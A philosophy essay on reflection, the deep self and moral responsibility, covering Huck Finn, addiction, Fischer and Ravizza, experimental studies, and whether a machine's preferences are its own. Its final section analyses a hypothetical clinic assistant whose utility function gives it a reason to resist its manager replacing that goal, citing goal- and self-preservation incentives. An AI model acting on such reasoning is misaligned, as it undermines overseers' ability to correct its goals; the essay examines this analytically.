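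Huck acted against his principles when he protected Jim, who had escaped from slavery. He believes he did wrong out of weakness, but most readers admire him for it. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, compared him with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who acted on his principles. Himmler seems to have felt some pity for his victims and thought it his duty to overcome it. It is easy to agree that Huck did better, but harder to explain how he can deserve praise for something he sincerely condemns.

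### Huck's whole self

Akrasia, or weakness of will, is acting against one's own better judgment, usually by doing something worse than one thinks one should. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, called Huck's case inverse akrasia because he does something better than he thinks he should. They used it to argue against theories that identify the real self with one part of a person, such as reason or higher-order desires. If Huck's considered judgment were his real self, his lie would be like the unwilling addict's injection, and he would deserve no credit for it.

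On their own theory, how much praise or blame people deserve for an action depends on how well the beliefs and desires behind it are integrated into their whole personality. These attitudes are well integrated if they are deep and do not conflict with other deep attitudes. It doesn't matter whether they come from reason or appetite. A kleptomaniac's urge to steal a scarf she doesn't want conflicts with almost everything else about her, so she is less to blame than a thief whose greed shows in the rest of his life.

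Huck's belief that he is robbing Jim's owner might also be deep. If so, his loyalty to Jim is less well integrated, and he seems to deserve less praise under the theory. Arpaly and Schroeder could answer that Huck cheerfully takes chickens and watermelons, so his respect for property can't be very deep. But a boy who had absorbed the same principle much more thoroughly and still couldn't betray Jim would have had more to overcome, and it is strange that he should deserve less praise for it.

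It also matters what Huck is responding to. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) argued that people deserve praise for doing right to the extent that they respond to what makes it right. On this view, Huck deserves praise if he is moved by the fact that Jim is a person with hopes and a family, even though Huck could not put it that way. If he had lied only because he disliked the two men, Jim would have been just as safe, but Huck would deserve much less credit.

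Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel, especially its final part, does not support the lessons Bennett and Arpaly drew from it. There, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's absurdly elaborate plan for freeing Jim, which keeps Jim locked up for weeks. This is a good reason to doubt that Twain's Huck fully sees Jim as a person. But the philosophical argument only requires that someone like Arpaly's Huck is possible, and he surely is.

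Huck's case refutes the view that people are responsible only for what they endorse. It does not refute the claim that exercising the capacity for evaluation is necessary, because Huck has exercised it. A second boy might tell the same lie out of the same feeling for Jim without ever asking himself whether he should. He seems to deserve as much praise as Huck, so exercising the capacity is probably not necessary for praise. But he could have asked, so his case does not refute the claim that people need the capacity.

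### Sripada on what people care about

Arpaly and Schroeder rejected talk of a real self, but as *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* points out, they were targeting theories that equate it with what a person reflectively endorses. Sripada (2015), in *Self-expression*, keeps the idea of a deep self and says that it consists of a person's cares. For example, a student may want to catch a bus to get to a chemistry class, which she is taking to become a doctor. If we keep asking why, we eventually find that she wants to relieve suffering for its own sake.

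Like Frankfurt in his later work, Sripada thinks that someone who cares about a thing wants to go on caring about it and has emotions that depend on how that thing fares. If offered a pill that would erase the care, she might decide to take it, but part of her would feel the loss. On Sripada's account, she is also motivated to promote the thing for its own sake and tends to judge it good or see reasons to pursue it.

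None of this requires her to examine her desires. She can even be wrong about what she cares about. Sripada adapts Watson's example of a man with a puritanical upbringing, who may think he cares about sexual propriety when he really cares about pleasing his family. People can also care about things that are worthless or cruel. Caring about something disposes them to think well of it, but something else may stop them from ever forming that judgment.

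Sripada then proposes that an action expresses the self if and only if it expresses one of the person's cares. An action expresses a motive if and only if the motive pushes strongly enough in favour of that action while the person's mind is producing it. A care can therefore help cause an action that doesn't express it. For example, a father whose son is missing in Afghanistan may worry until his head aches and then take an aspirin. His love for his son is among the causes, but he doesn't take the aspirin out of love.

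By this definition, Huck's lie expresses his concern for Jim. The definition also covers reactions that people don't decide to have. In another of Sripada's examples, a film director who cares only about his own success feels nothing but jealousy when his son wins an award. He never endorsed the jealousy, and he could not have prevented it by deciding to be pleased, but it clearly shows what matters to him.

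Sripada treats Frankfurt's endorsement as a highly reflective process. This is not quite fair to Frankfurt's 1971 view, which allowed that people can have second-order volitions without deliberating. A Frankfurtian could say that the second boy has such a volition in favour of his sympathy but hasn't noticed it, though this won't work for Huck, who is ashamed of his sympathy.

Reis-Dennis (2017), in *Responsibility and the shallow self*, argues that blame can be justified even when an action reveals nothing important about the person's deep self, cares or judgments. Suppose a devoted aunt snaps at her nephew, and the outburst has nothing to do with anything she cares about. His anger at her may still be justified. If so, Sripada's theory explains why some actions reveal a person but is too narrow as a theory of blame.

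### Giving in to temptation

Fischer and Dana Nelkin have both raised weakness of will as an objection to deep-self theories. For example, a man might promise to drive his mother to hospital at six in the morning, judge at midnight that he should go home from the bar, and stay for another three hours anyway. If people act freely only when they endorse what they do, he did not stay freely, and his mother has no grounds for complaint.

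Frankfurt can avoid the objection by saying that endorsement is sufficient for responsibility but not necessary. He then needs another explanation of why the man is to blame, and the usual one is that the man was able to control himself and didn't. *Receptivity and the Will* (2009) quotes Wallace, who thought that rational agents can choose independently of their desires and can misuse this power. The man can treat his wish to do the right thing as just another desire and choose against it. Wallace suggested that this may be a "hazardous by-product" of the capacity for self-determination.

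Watson raised a difficulty for this kind of explanation in 1977. If the man could have resisted, we need to explain why he didn't. If he chose not to try, Watson thought, he must have decided that resisting wasn't worth the effort, so he changed his mind and did not act against his judgment. If he underestimated how much effort he needed, he made a mistake rather than showing weakness. Watson concluded that weak-willed people can't resist at the time, and that we blame them for lacking the self-control we expect ordinary adults to develop. His first step seems too quick, because the man might choose not to try while still believing that he ought to, which would also be weakness of will.

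August Gorman explains the difference between weakness and compulsion without relying on whether the person could have resisted. If weak-willed people reflected, they would give some weight to acting on their desire for a reason other than getting rid of it. The man in the bar enjoys the company and thinks that counts for something, while the hand-washer wants only to stop the urge. Identification theorists can therefore attribute staying in the bar to the man, even though he did not fully endorse it. Gorman's account is less helpful with an addict who thinks the pleasure of the drug is worth something but would give anything to be able to refuse it.

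Sripada has the same trouble with addiction. He thinks that a self can contain conflicting cares, and that an action expresses the self if it expresses any of them. A dieter who eats cake may care about her health and also be self-indulgent, and her self-indulgence is a flaw in her, not an outside force. But the unwilling addict presumably cares about pleasure too, so taking the drug would seem to express his self. Sripada answers that it does not, because the addict ranks his health and relationships far above the drug's pleasure. But the dieter may rank her health just as far above cake, and Sripada still holds her responsible. He needs to explain why such a ranking excuses the addict but not the dieter.

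McConnell argues in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?* that Sripada's theory, applied to real addicts, wrongly implies that people struggling to recover are to blame for their relapses. Someone who drinks again after a bad week may really care about the comfort that drinking brings, but that seems a poor reason to treat the relapse like any other choice.

Agnieszka Jaworska also warns against assuming that people lack autonomy when they choose against their values. In *Caring, minimal autonomy, and the limits of liberalism*, she discusses Lazaroff, a patient who "chose badly" according to the surgeon Atul Gawande. Lazaroff had not wanted to die on machines, but he asked for a dangerous operation that made such a death more likely. His choice may have gone against his stated values and still come from something he cared about, such as staying alive.

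Weakness of will is therefore another reason to reject the view that people are responsible only for what they endorse. It is compatible with the view that they need a capacity for evaluation, since nobody can act against their own judgment without being able to make one. But the hand-washer can make such judgments too. The usual explanation of the difference between her and the man in the bar is that he has a capacity for self-control that she lacks.

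### Fischer and Ravizza's test

Snellen (2023) finds a promising account of responsibility for weak-willed actions in the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose book *Responsibility and Control* (1998) is the main rival to theories based on endorsement. *An Analysis of Fischer and Ravizza’s View of Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness* explains that they thought responsibility requires guidance control rather than the ability to do otherwise. People could have guidance control even if determinism is true.

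Fischer illustrates guidance control with a learner driver who steers to the right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to go any other way, her instructor would have turned the car right himself. She could not have made the car go anywhere else, but she did guide it. For a person to have guidance control, the process that produces the action must be their own and must be moderately responsive to reasons.

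To test whether the man in the bar was moderately responsive, we can go through four steps:

1. Identify the process that actually led him to stay. Suppose it was his ordinary thinking about what to do.
2. Keep that process the same, and imagine situations in which he would have had sufficient reason to leave. His mother might have phoned in tears, or the bar might have caught fire.
3. Ask which of these reasons he would have recognised. They must form an understandable pattern and include some moral reasons. If he would see a fine of £100 as a good reason to leave but not a fine of £200, he fails.
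4. Ask whether he would have left for any of these reasons. One is enough.

The man would have left if his mother had phoned, so he passes Fischer and Ravizza's test and is responsible for staying. The test sets a high standard for recognising reasons but a low one for acting on them, because they thought that a process able to react to one good reason can react to any.

Mele's case of a man with agoraphobia makes this hard to believe. The man has not left his house for ten years, even for his daughter's wedding next door, and would go outside only if the house were burning down. He seems to pass the fourth step, but few people would blame him for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza could require people to react to more reasons than this, though it is hard to say how many. They could also say that the fire would set off a different process, such as panic, but then they need a rule for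 deciding when one process has replaced another.

None of the steps requires desires about desires. The fisherman who never examines his love of the sea passes because he would stay ashore if he heard a storm warning. But the process must also be his own, and that requires a little reflection. Fischer and Ravizza held that people make such processes their own by coming to see themselves as the source of what they do, and as fair targets for other people's anger and gratitude. The fisherman probably learned to see himself this way as a child, when his parents scolded him. He can hold this view of himself without ever asking which of his desires should move him.

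The unwilling addict recognises excellent reasons not to take the drug, but if his craving is irresistible, none of them would make him stop. He then fails the fourth step, so he is not responsible for taking it. Frankfurt agreed, but because the addict takes the drug against his will.

The two explanations differ over an addict who hates his craving just as much but would have resisted it today if his employer had been testing for drugs. He can be responsible on Fischer and Ravizza's account, but he isn't if responsibility requires endorsement. Fischer and Ravizza's verdict seems better, provided that we blame him less because resisting would have been so hard. *Responsibility and Addiction* also argues that theories based on responsiveness to reasons account for responsible agency better than theories based on the quality of a person's will.

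The willing addict is a harder case for Fischer's test. Sripada, like Frankfurt, holds him responsible, and argues that the test wrongly excuses him because his craving would defeat any reason to stop. A defender of Fischer could reply that the willing addict takes the drug because he enjoys it, which is a different process from the craving. But both processes are present, and Fischer's theory does not make clear which one to test.

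Sripada also thinks Wolf's swimmer fails the test, because she is too good a person to let a child drown. This objection is weaker, because if a lifeguard had shouted that another swimmer would only get in his way, she would have had good reason to stay on the beach and presumably would have stayed. The jealous director is a better counterexample, because he already has every reason to be happy for his son and is jealous anyway.

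If Fischer and Ravizza are right, people can be responsible without evaluating their desires. The claim that they must be *able* to do so is harder to refute, because an adult who can recognise moral reasons and sees himself as answerable to other people can probably also ask whether a desire is worth acting on.

### Caring in children and in people with Alzheimer's disease

Jaworska's *Caring and Internality* (2007) argues that neither caring nor internality (a desire being the person's own) has to depend on reflection. As Sripada explains, Jaworska extends Bratman's argument about policies to cares, which also help to hold a person's life together over time. Frankfurt counted all very young children as wantons, but small children have cares long before they have policies. A three-year-old who sees her father crying, for example, may bring him her favourite blanket, keep checking on him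 all evening and cheer up only when he does.

Alzheimer's disease can leave people able to care but much less able to reflect. According to Philosophy Talk's *Paternalism and Health*, Jaworska distinguishes the ability to have a conception of what is good from the abilities to criticise it, make decisions based on it and carry them out. She thinks people in the early stages of the disease may still form convictions when some of the other abilities are failing.

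This matters when patients seem to want something different from what they wanted before. Suppose a woman who prized her independence wrote that doctors should not prolong her life if she developed dementia. She now has moderate Alzheimer's disease and no longer cares about independence, but she loves seeing her family. Ronald Dworkin held that someone who has lost the capacity to act from her own convictions is no longer autonomous, so her earlier wishes should guide her care.

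The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* points out that this capacity combines the ability to have genuine values with the ability to work out how to act on them. The woman may be too confused to arrange a visit from her son but still value him as much as ever. In a 1999 paper, Jaworska argued that the ability to value matters most. As long as the woman has it, others should let her present values guide how they treat her, and they can help her act on those values.

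Jaworska's argument shows that we should respect what the woman cares about, but it doesn't follow that we may blame her. If she pours away a neighbour's medicine because she thinks it is poison, she acts from her own kindness, but nobody could fairly resent her for the result. Sripada goes further and thinks that young children and people with limited powers of reflection can be morally responsible in some contexts. That is believable if he means that their actions show what matters to them, but much less so if he means that they must answer to other people's demands, which they may not be able to understand.

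Suppose the fisherman is now eighty and has Alzheimer's disease. He can no longer ask whether his love of the sea is a good thing to live by, but he walks to the harbour every morning and weeps when his daughter sells the boat. It is hard to deny that this love is his own. Someone who thinks the capacity for evaluation is necessary could say that it is his because he was once able to question it. But that answer doesn't work for a man who is devoted to his sister and whose disability has always prevented such reflection. When he saves her the last biscuit, he is acting on a devotion that is his own.

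So the capacity to evaluate one's own values is probably not necessary for attributability. It is more likely to be necessary for accountability, although being able to recognise other people's demands as reasons may be enough. Frankfurt could still deny that this man has free will, since the man has never been able to want a different will from the one he has.

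## What do experiments show about reflection, the self and responsibility?

Philosophers writing about reflection and freedom often rely on how they expect people to judge imaginary cases, for example that readers will excuse JoJo and admire Huck. Since the early 2000s, researchers have put cases like these to people with little or no training in philosophy. Psychologists have also tested how well people know their own reasons, and clinicians have studied how real addicts respond to their cravings.

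### The passenger who wanted to shoot

Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005), in *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, asked whether people hold a man more responsible for a killing he was forced to commit if he also wanted to commit it. In their story, Bill learns on holiday that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. On the flight home, hijackers hand Bill a pistol and order him to shoot Frank. In one version, Bill has already decided to kill Frank and shoots him without reluctance. In the other, he has decided not to stand in the couple's way, and the order horrifies him.

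The pressure on Bill also varied. In the mildest version, troops have surrounded the plane and he could try to stall. In the next, the hijackers point four machine guns at him and will kill him, Frank and ten others if he refuses. In the most extreme, they inject him with a drug that makes disobedience impossible, and he watches his own hand pull the trigger.

Seventy-two students read stories with the first two levels of pressure, and another 48 read stories with all three. They rated Bill's responsibility for the death from 1 to 7.

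| | Bill might have resisted | Machine guns | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill wants to kill Frank | 5.49 | 4.81 | 3.25 |
| Bill does not want to | 4.38 | 3.11 | 2.25 |

Wanting to kill Frank raised Bill's score by at least a point at every level. Woolfolk and his co-authors concluded that ordinary people sometimes agree with Frankfurt that a person can be responsible without having an alternative. Similarly, in a later experiment with 204 people, a father who wanted to give his daughter a kidney got just as much credit when he had no choice.

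The drug results support Frankfurt less clearly than this suggests. Even the Bill who wanted to kill Frank scored 3.25, below the middle of the scale. He had also planned a murder before the hijackers appeared, so some students may have blamed him for the plan. Only about eight students read each version in the second experiment.

The story also doesn't say whether Bill wants his desire to kill Frank to be the one that moves him, so he could be a wanton. David Pizarro, Eric Uhlmann and Peter Salovey (2003) came closer to testing second-order desires. They compared a man who smashes a car window in uncontrollable anger with one who gives away his jacket in uncontrollable sympathy. People blamed the first man less because he had lost control, but losing control did not reduce their praise for the second. The researchers proposed that people assume a man would rather not have such anger but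 is glad of such sympathy. Woolfolk and colleagues report that changing what people believed about these second-order desires changed their praise and blame.

### Blame for JoJo, praise for Tom

Wolf thought it doubtful that JoJo, the dictator's son, is responsible for his cruelty. Faraci and Shoemaker gave each of three versions of his story to 30 students and asked them to rate how blameworthy he was on a scale from 1 to 7. JoJo scored 5.8 when the story didn't describe his childhood, 4.77 in Wolf's version, and 4.93 in a version where he had spent a year abroad and seen rulers treat their subjects well. So a terrible childhood reduced the blame, but nobody who read Wolf's version thought JoJo was blameless.

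The year abroad made no significant difference to the ratings. This result fits two explanations. Wolf could say people thought JoJo was unable to learn from the year abroad, while Faraci and Shoemaker could say people thought he would find it hard to learn from it.

*Huck vs. JoJo* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2014) compared blame with praise using stories about Tom, a racist who sees a black man trip and fall. Tom either grew up on an isolated island where people taught him racism, or grew up in New Orleans, learned to respect everyone, and chose racism as an adult. About 84 people read each of the four stories.

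| | Respectful upbringing | Racist upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for spitting on the man | 6.68 | 5.40 |
| Praise for helping him up against his own principles | 4.28 | 5.40 |

Like Huck, the Tom from the island gets substantial praise for doing something he thinks is wrong. In a post for Oxford University Press (2015), Shoemaker wrote that he and Faraci had studied this several times with the same results, though a bad upbringing increased praise in some studies and only failed to reduce praise in others.

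Faraci and Shoemaker explain both rows of the table by how hard it is for each Tom to see what is right. It is harder for the island Tom, so he deserves less blame when he fails and more praise when he succeeds. But the New Orleans Tom had become a racist despite a good upbringing, and people may have been reluctant to praise him because they blamed him for that.

### Why does manipulation seem to excuse?

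People who excuse a victim of manipulation may think either that something is wrong with his mind or that somebody else is the real source of his action. Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, tried to find out which. He recruited 240 people online to read about another character called Bill, who thinks calmly about his values, kills Mrs White and wholeheartedly endorses having done so. Half read that Dr Z had raised Bill from infancy to want her dead. The others read that Dr Z had planned to do this but never did, and that Bill came to hate Mrs White by chance.

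Thirty-six per cent of participants who read that Dr Z had carried out his plan agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 91 per cent of the others. Participants also rated whether Bill lacked important information and whether the killing conflicted with who he was deep down. In Sripada's statistical model, these two beliefs accounted for 82 per cent of the effect of manipulation on judgments about free will. If the model is right, people excuse Bill because they think Dr Z damaged him, and a compatibilist can agree with them.

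Sripada then gave 120 more people the manipulation story with an extra paragraph explaining that Bill had learned about right and wrong and knew the truth about Mrs White. This time 66 per cent said he acted of his own free will. The extra paragraph made people much less likely to think Bill was ignorant, but hardly changed how many thought the killing conflicted with his deeper self. The belief that Bill was ignorant had probably caused much of the original effect.

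Murray and Lombrozo have replicated the finding that manipulation lowers ratings of responsibility. Sripada's explanation is more controversial. His model assumes that people first judge whether an action fits Bill's deeper self and then decide whether he is free, but they might reason in the opposite order. One of his statements about the deeper self was that Bill killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to". Someone could agree with that just because she thinks Dr. Z was the real source of the murder.

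Björnsson collected new data and argues in *Outsourcing the deep self* that most of the effect of manipulation does not depend on worries about Bill's deeper self. He thinks people doubt that the killing reflects who Bill is because they first conclude that factors outside his control ultimately explain it. That would support Pereboom's view that manipulation excuses people for a reason that applies to everyone in a deterministic world.

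### Where people see the true self

People's own moral views also affect what they consider part of someone's true self. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe described Mark, a Christian who is attracted to men but believes that homosexuality is wrong and teaches others to resist it. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to say that Mark's attraction was part of his true self.

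On Frankfurt's account, this should depend on Mark's own attitude to the attraction. He rejects it and wants his religious convictions to move him, so he has withdrawn himself from it, as the unwilling addict does from his craving. Many participants apparently relied instead on what they themselves approved of. Björnsson adds that Newman and his colleagues also found a tendency to associate the true self more with feelings than with moral beliefs. This goes against both Frankfurt and Watson, who would expect Mark's considered view to count for more.

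According to the theory behind these findings, as Faraci and Shoemaker summarise it in *Good Selves, True Selves*, most people think others are essentially good. If so, some people may have excused Bill because they assumed he was a decent man underneath what Dr Z had done to him. They may have praised the island Tom because they thought his kindness revealed who he really was.

A defender of Frankfurt can reply that Frankfurt wanted to know which desires a person stands behind, not how people use the phrase "true self", and that Mark's neighbours could all be wrong about which desires Mark stands behind. This seems fair, but it makes it harder to support Frankfurt's theory by saying that everyone can see the craving is not really the addict's own, since some people may think so only because they disapprove of drugs.

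Surveys can therefore test philosophers' claims about ordinary opinion, such as Wolf's claim about JoJo, but not whether anybody has free will. If 91 per cent of people call Bill free, they may be applying their concept correctly or sharing a mistake. Surveys matter more to followers of P. F. Strawson, who think that our practices of praise and blame largely determine what responsibility is. But even they need not accept every reaction, because people can criticise their own practices as unfair.

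The findings also vary in reliability. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (Cova, 2018) reports that 20 research teams in eight countries repeated 40 studies in the field, about 70 per cent of which replicated. That is a respectable rate, but a result based on eight students per story still needs repeating.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the fifteen pairs, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

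Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the switches at the time. They detected no more than about a quarter even if we count everyone who later claimed to have been suspicious. Most explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this choice blindness.

Faces may not matter much to people, so Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) tested moral opinions instead. They asked 160 people to rate statements on a questionnaire, such as the claim that an action that might harm the innocent can still be permissible. They then used a hidden strip of paper to reverse the meaning of two statements, leaving the participants' ratings unchanged. When asked to explain their answers, 69 per cent of participants missed at least one of the reversals, and many argued fluently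 for the opposite of what they had just said.

These arguments can also change what people think afterwards. Strandberg and his colleagues (2018) reversed some of participants' answers about political issues, and they corrected only about half the changes. A week later, participants' opinions had moved towards the altered answers, and had moved further if they had given arguments for them. The researchers repeated the experiment with 232 people and found the same thing.

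Watson identified a person's values with what that person would say in a calm and honest moment. The participants who filled in the forms were calm and presumably honest, but some would have defended either answer. Still, it is reasonable to trust a form one filled in five minutes ago, and some participants may never have had a settled view about harming the innocent. Nobody has shown that a committed pacifist would defend bombing a village because approval was marked on her form. The experiments do establish that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that someone has reflected on a value before.

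### Doris against reflection

John Doris, who had worked on the hijacking study, used findings like these in *Talking to Our Selves* (2015) to attack the view that human agency depends on accurate reflection. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If reflection makes an action the person's own, she must have a fairly accurate idea of why she is doing it.
2. Behaviour often has causes that people don't notice and would not accept as reasons if they did.
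3. For almost any particular action, we can't rule out a cause of this kind.
4. So if agency requires accurate reflection, we are hardly ever entitled to say that someone has exercised it.

In one of his examples, Melissa Bateson and her colleagues (2006) hung a picture above the price list in a university coffee room where people were supposed to pay for drinks through an honesty box. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in weeks when the picture showed eyes as in weeks when it showed flowers, though hardly anyone would give a picture as a reason for paying.

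Doris rejected the first step of the argument rather than conclude that nobody is an agent. On his view, people exercise agency when their actions express their values, even if they are wrong about why they acted. They work out what they value largely by explaining themselves to other people, and even an inaccurate explanation can help, because they may then try to live up to it.

Some of the evidence for the second step has weakened. In 2017, Stefanie Northover and her colleagues combined many experiments and found that pictures of eyes did not make people more generous overall. Other laboratories have, however, reproduced choice blindness. But even when an unnoticed cause does affect behavior, it need not undermine agency. A lecturer may pay for her coffee because a picture of eyes reminds her of a rule she accepts. The picture explains why she remembered the rule that day, but she acts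 on it because she is honest.

The best reply to Doris is that reflection can shape conduct without supervising each action. *Situationism and Agency* takes this view, arguing that people who know how situations influence them are better able to resist the harmful effects. In the late 1970s, Arthur Beaman and his colleagues taught some students that bystanders often fail to help when others present do nothing. Two weeks later, about 43 per cent of them stopped to help a stranger while another person ignored him, compared with 25 per cent of students who had not had the lesson.

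Planning helps too. Sheina Orbell and her colleagues (1997) studied women who intended to examine their breasts for lumps. Among those with strong intentions, all who wrote down when and where they would do it reported a month later that they had done so, compared with 53 per cent of those who made no such plan. Bratman's head teacher also relies on planning when she decides in advance to give no weight to spite.

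Doris can answer that people are never taught about most influences on them, and that nobody can plan for a cause she has never heard of. He is probably right that people cannot check the real causes of most of what they do. A theory that requires such a check would make free action very rare. But the woman who returned a wallet at fifty because of a decision she made at twenty did not need to make that check. Her decision had to have some lasting effect on what she does, and the planning experiments suggest that decisions can have such effects.

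### Do real addicts resemble Frankfurt's?

Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to stop but can't resist his craving. For *Strong-willed but not successful* (2016), Anke Snoek, Neil Levy and Jeanette Kennett drew on interviews with 69 people dependent on alcohol or opioids. Like the unwilling addict, many of these people wanted to stop, and they did not think they lacked willpower. Recovery seemed to depend more on practical strategies, such as staying away from certain places and friends, than on trying harder to resist.

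Other users are less like Frankfurt's addict. Hanna Pickard, a philosopher who has worked in a clinic, argues that many people with long-standing addictions use drugs for a purpose, often to relieve misery when they have no better way to do so. A woman who drinks to get through the evening may hate what drinking is doing to her and still see some point in drinking tonight. Unlike Frankfurt's addict, who takes one side wholeheartedly, she has good reasons on both sides and may change her mind several times a day.

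The second part, that the craving is irresistible, has been easier to test. Stephen Higgins and his colleagues (1994) randomly divided 40 people in treatment for cocaine dependence into two groups. Both groups had counselling, and one also earned vouchers for urine samples without cocaine. The first clean sample was worth $2.50 and each further one more, but a positive sample returned the value to $2.50. People with vouchers stayed off cocaine for an average of 11.7 weeks in a row, compared with 6 weeks for the others. Treatment was completed by 75 per cent of the voucher group and 40 per cent of the other group.

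Hypatia Bolívar and her colleagues (2021) reviewed studies covering more than 10,000 patients on medication for opioid addiction. They found that rewards like these also reduced the patients' use of cocaine and other stimulants, with a standardised effect of 0.70, which clinicians usually count as medium to large.

A few dollars could not defeat a craving as strong as Frankfurt supposed, so many real cravings must be resistible, at least when there is a prompt reward for resisting. But the trial results are averages, and some people in every trial go on using. The trials also don't show that anyone who responds to a voucher could have stopped just as easily without it. A father in treatment already has a far better reason to stop than $2.50, since he may lose his children. But the voucher arrives this week, and losing his children may seem a long way off. His problem may be that what he values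 most does not affect him strongly enough when he has to choose.

In *Addiction and Fallibility* (2018), Sripada suggests another way for a person to be in serious difficulty without ever facing an irresistible desire. Self-control occasionally fails, and an addict has to use it again and again. To take some made-up numbers, suppose he has a 99 per cent chance of resisting each craving and has ten cravings a day. His chance of getting through ten days is:

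$$
0.99^{100} \approx 0.37
$$

He will probably relapse within a fortnight, even though he was very likely to resist each craving.

Over a longer period, many people do stop. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and her colleagues (2011) used a large American survey to estimate the lifetime chance that a dependent person would stop being dependent, and found it was about 84 per cent for nicotine, 91 per cent for alcohol and 99 per cent for cocaine. These figures are probably too high, because household surveys miss people who have died or are homeless. They still make it hard to believe that addiction usually permanently removes the ability to stop.

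Frankfurt's example can still serve its purpose in his theory, because someone with an irresistible craving is possible. But we can't assume that a real user is blameless because Frankfurt's unwilling addict is. Many real users are more like the addict who would have abstained if he had faced a drug test at work. If such a man has resisted 99 times this month and takes the drug once, he is not simply a victim of his desire, but he deserves much less blame than someone who never tried to resist.

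## What would a machine need for its preferences to count as its own?

Suppose a clinic uses an assistant program to run its appointment book. A programmer has given the assistant a utility function, U, which scores outcomes by how many appointments patients keep over the next year. The assistant estimates the outcomes of each action it could take, such as sending a reminder or double-booking a slot, and takes the action with the highest expected score. It learns which patients tend to forget and changes its plans accordingly, but it never changes U.

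Like the agent in decision theory, this assistant ranks outcomes but has no opinion about the ranking. Several recent writers have proposed conditions for a machine to have free will, be a person or bear responsibility, and they disagree about whether the machine would need such an opinion.

### Why the assistant would keep its goal

The clinic's manager is thinking of replacing U with another function, V, which scores outcomes by how many urgent patients see a doctor within a week. If the assistant can predict how it would behave with each function, it can compare the two futures. The figures here are fictional.

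| | Appointments kept (U) | Urgent patients seen within a week (V) |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant keeps U | 9,000 | 300 |
| The assistant gets V | 8,200 | 450 |

The change is an improvement as measured by V, but the assistant judges only by U. Since 9,000 is more than 8,200, it ranks keeping U above losing it, and so has a reason to influence the manager's decision if it can. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Francis Rhys Ward, 2025) cites work by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom on why agents with very different final goals may all have an incentive to preserve themselves. The same reasoning applies to preserving their goals, because a later version of the assistant with a different goal would do less to achieve its present goal.

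Unlike the student choosing between concerts and films, the assistant has no difficulty deciding which values to judge by. To question U, it would need a standard by which filling the appointment book might not be worth doing, and it has none. It might still have a reason to accept V. If the manager would otherwise switch it off and leave the phones unanswered, 8,200 kept appointments might be the best it could get. It would then give up its goal without having found anything wrong with that goal.

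A programmer could instead write a function that scores outcomes by what the clinic's staff would approve of after careful thought. The assistant would then have a reason to find out what that is, and might stop trying to fill the appointment book. An observer could easily mistake this for a change in its deepest values, even though the function had stayed the same.

The assistant ranks keeping U above losing it, so it has a preference about its own preferences. Frankfurt might have to call this a second-order volition, because he let people form volitions for any reason or none. But the assistant prefers to keep U only because that leads to more kept appointments, much as a smoker might want to lose her taste for cigarettes only because she would earn a bonus, so Taylor would call it a simple weigher. A machine's resistance to changes in its goals is therefore poor evidence that it has evaluated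 them.

### List's three conditions

The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks a system can have free will without evaluating its values. He requires three things:

- Intentional agency: the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its intentional states make the difference to what it does. Without the intention it would not have acted, and with the same intention in similar circumstances it would act again.

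List does not require an agent to have control over what shaped its personality and preferences. He says that nobody could have such control, and that judges don't ask for it when they distinguish a planned crime from harm done while sleepwalking.

Alternative possibilities look like the hardest condition for a computer to meet, since the exact state of its circuits may allow only one next step. List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the computer. A hundred different circuit states might all correspond to the assistant believing that Mr Shah forgets appointments and aiming to fill the appointment book. In seventy of those states it would text him, and in the other thirty it would phone. If we describe the assistant only by its beliefs and goals, both actions are possible. List thinks this is the right level for questions about free will, in people as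 well as machines.

But we could describe almost anything as having beliefs and options. A thermostat "believes" the room is cold and "chooses" to turn on the heating. List follows Daniel Dennett, who held that we should treat something as an agent when doing so helps us predict it, but List treats a good explanation as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent. He denies that a simple chess computer has free will, because we can explain its moves just as well without mentioning choice. For the same reason, the clinic's assistant lacks free will if it follows a few dozen rules. But List's conditions imply that an assistant with the same goal has free will if it is so complex that nobody can make sense of its behaviour without citing its beliefs and goals.

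Frank Martela has used List's conditions to argue that agents built on language models already have "functional free will". List makes no such claim about current systems, and he dislikes the phrase because it suggests a lesser kind of free will.

List says that people who act out of compulsion don't meet his conditions, but it is hard to see which one the hand-washer fails. She has a desire to wash, and her intention makes the difference to whether she does. If the bathroom tap breaks and she goes to the kitchen, we explain this by assuming that she considered her options and picked one. List could say that compulsion removes her alternatives, but then he needs an account of alternatives that goes beyond the ones we assume when we explain what she does. He allows that the conditions may need fine-tuning, but if that means adding something about her rejecting her own desire, his account will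 have to include the evaluation of one's own desires.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* criticises List for confusing free will with functional autonomy, which is the ability to pursue fixed ends flexibly without anyone stepping in. It argues that a free system must also be able to revise its ultimate goals in light of its values, which requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt and pride. It warns that if functional autonomy counted as free will, developers could escape blame by saying that the system made the decision.

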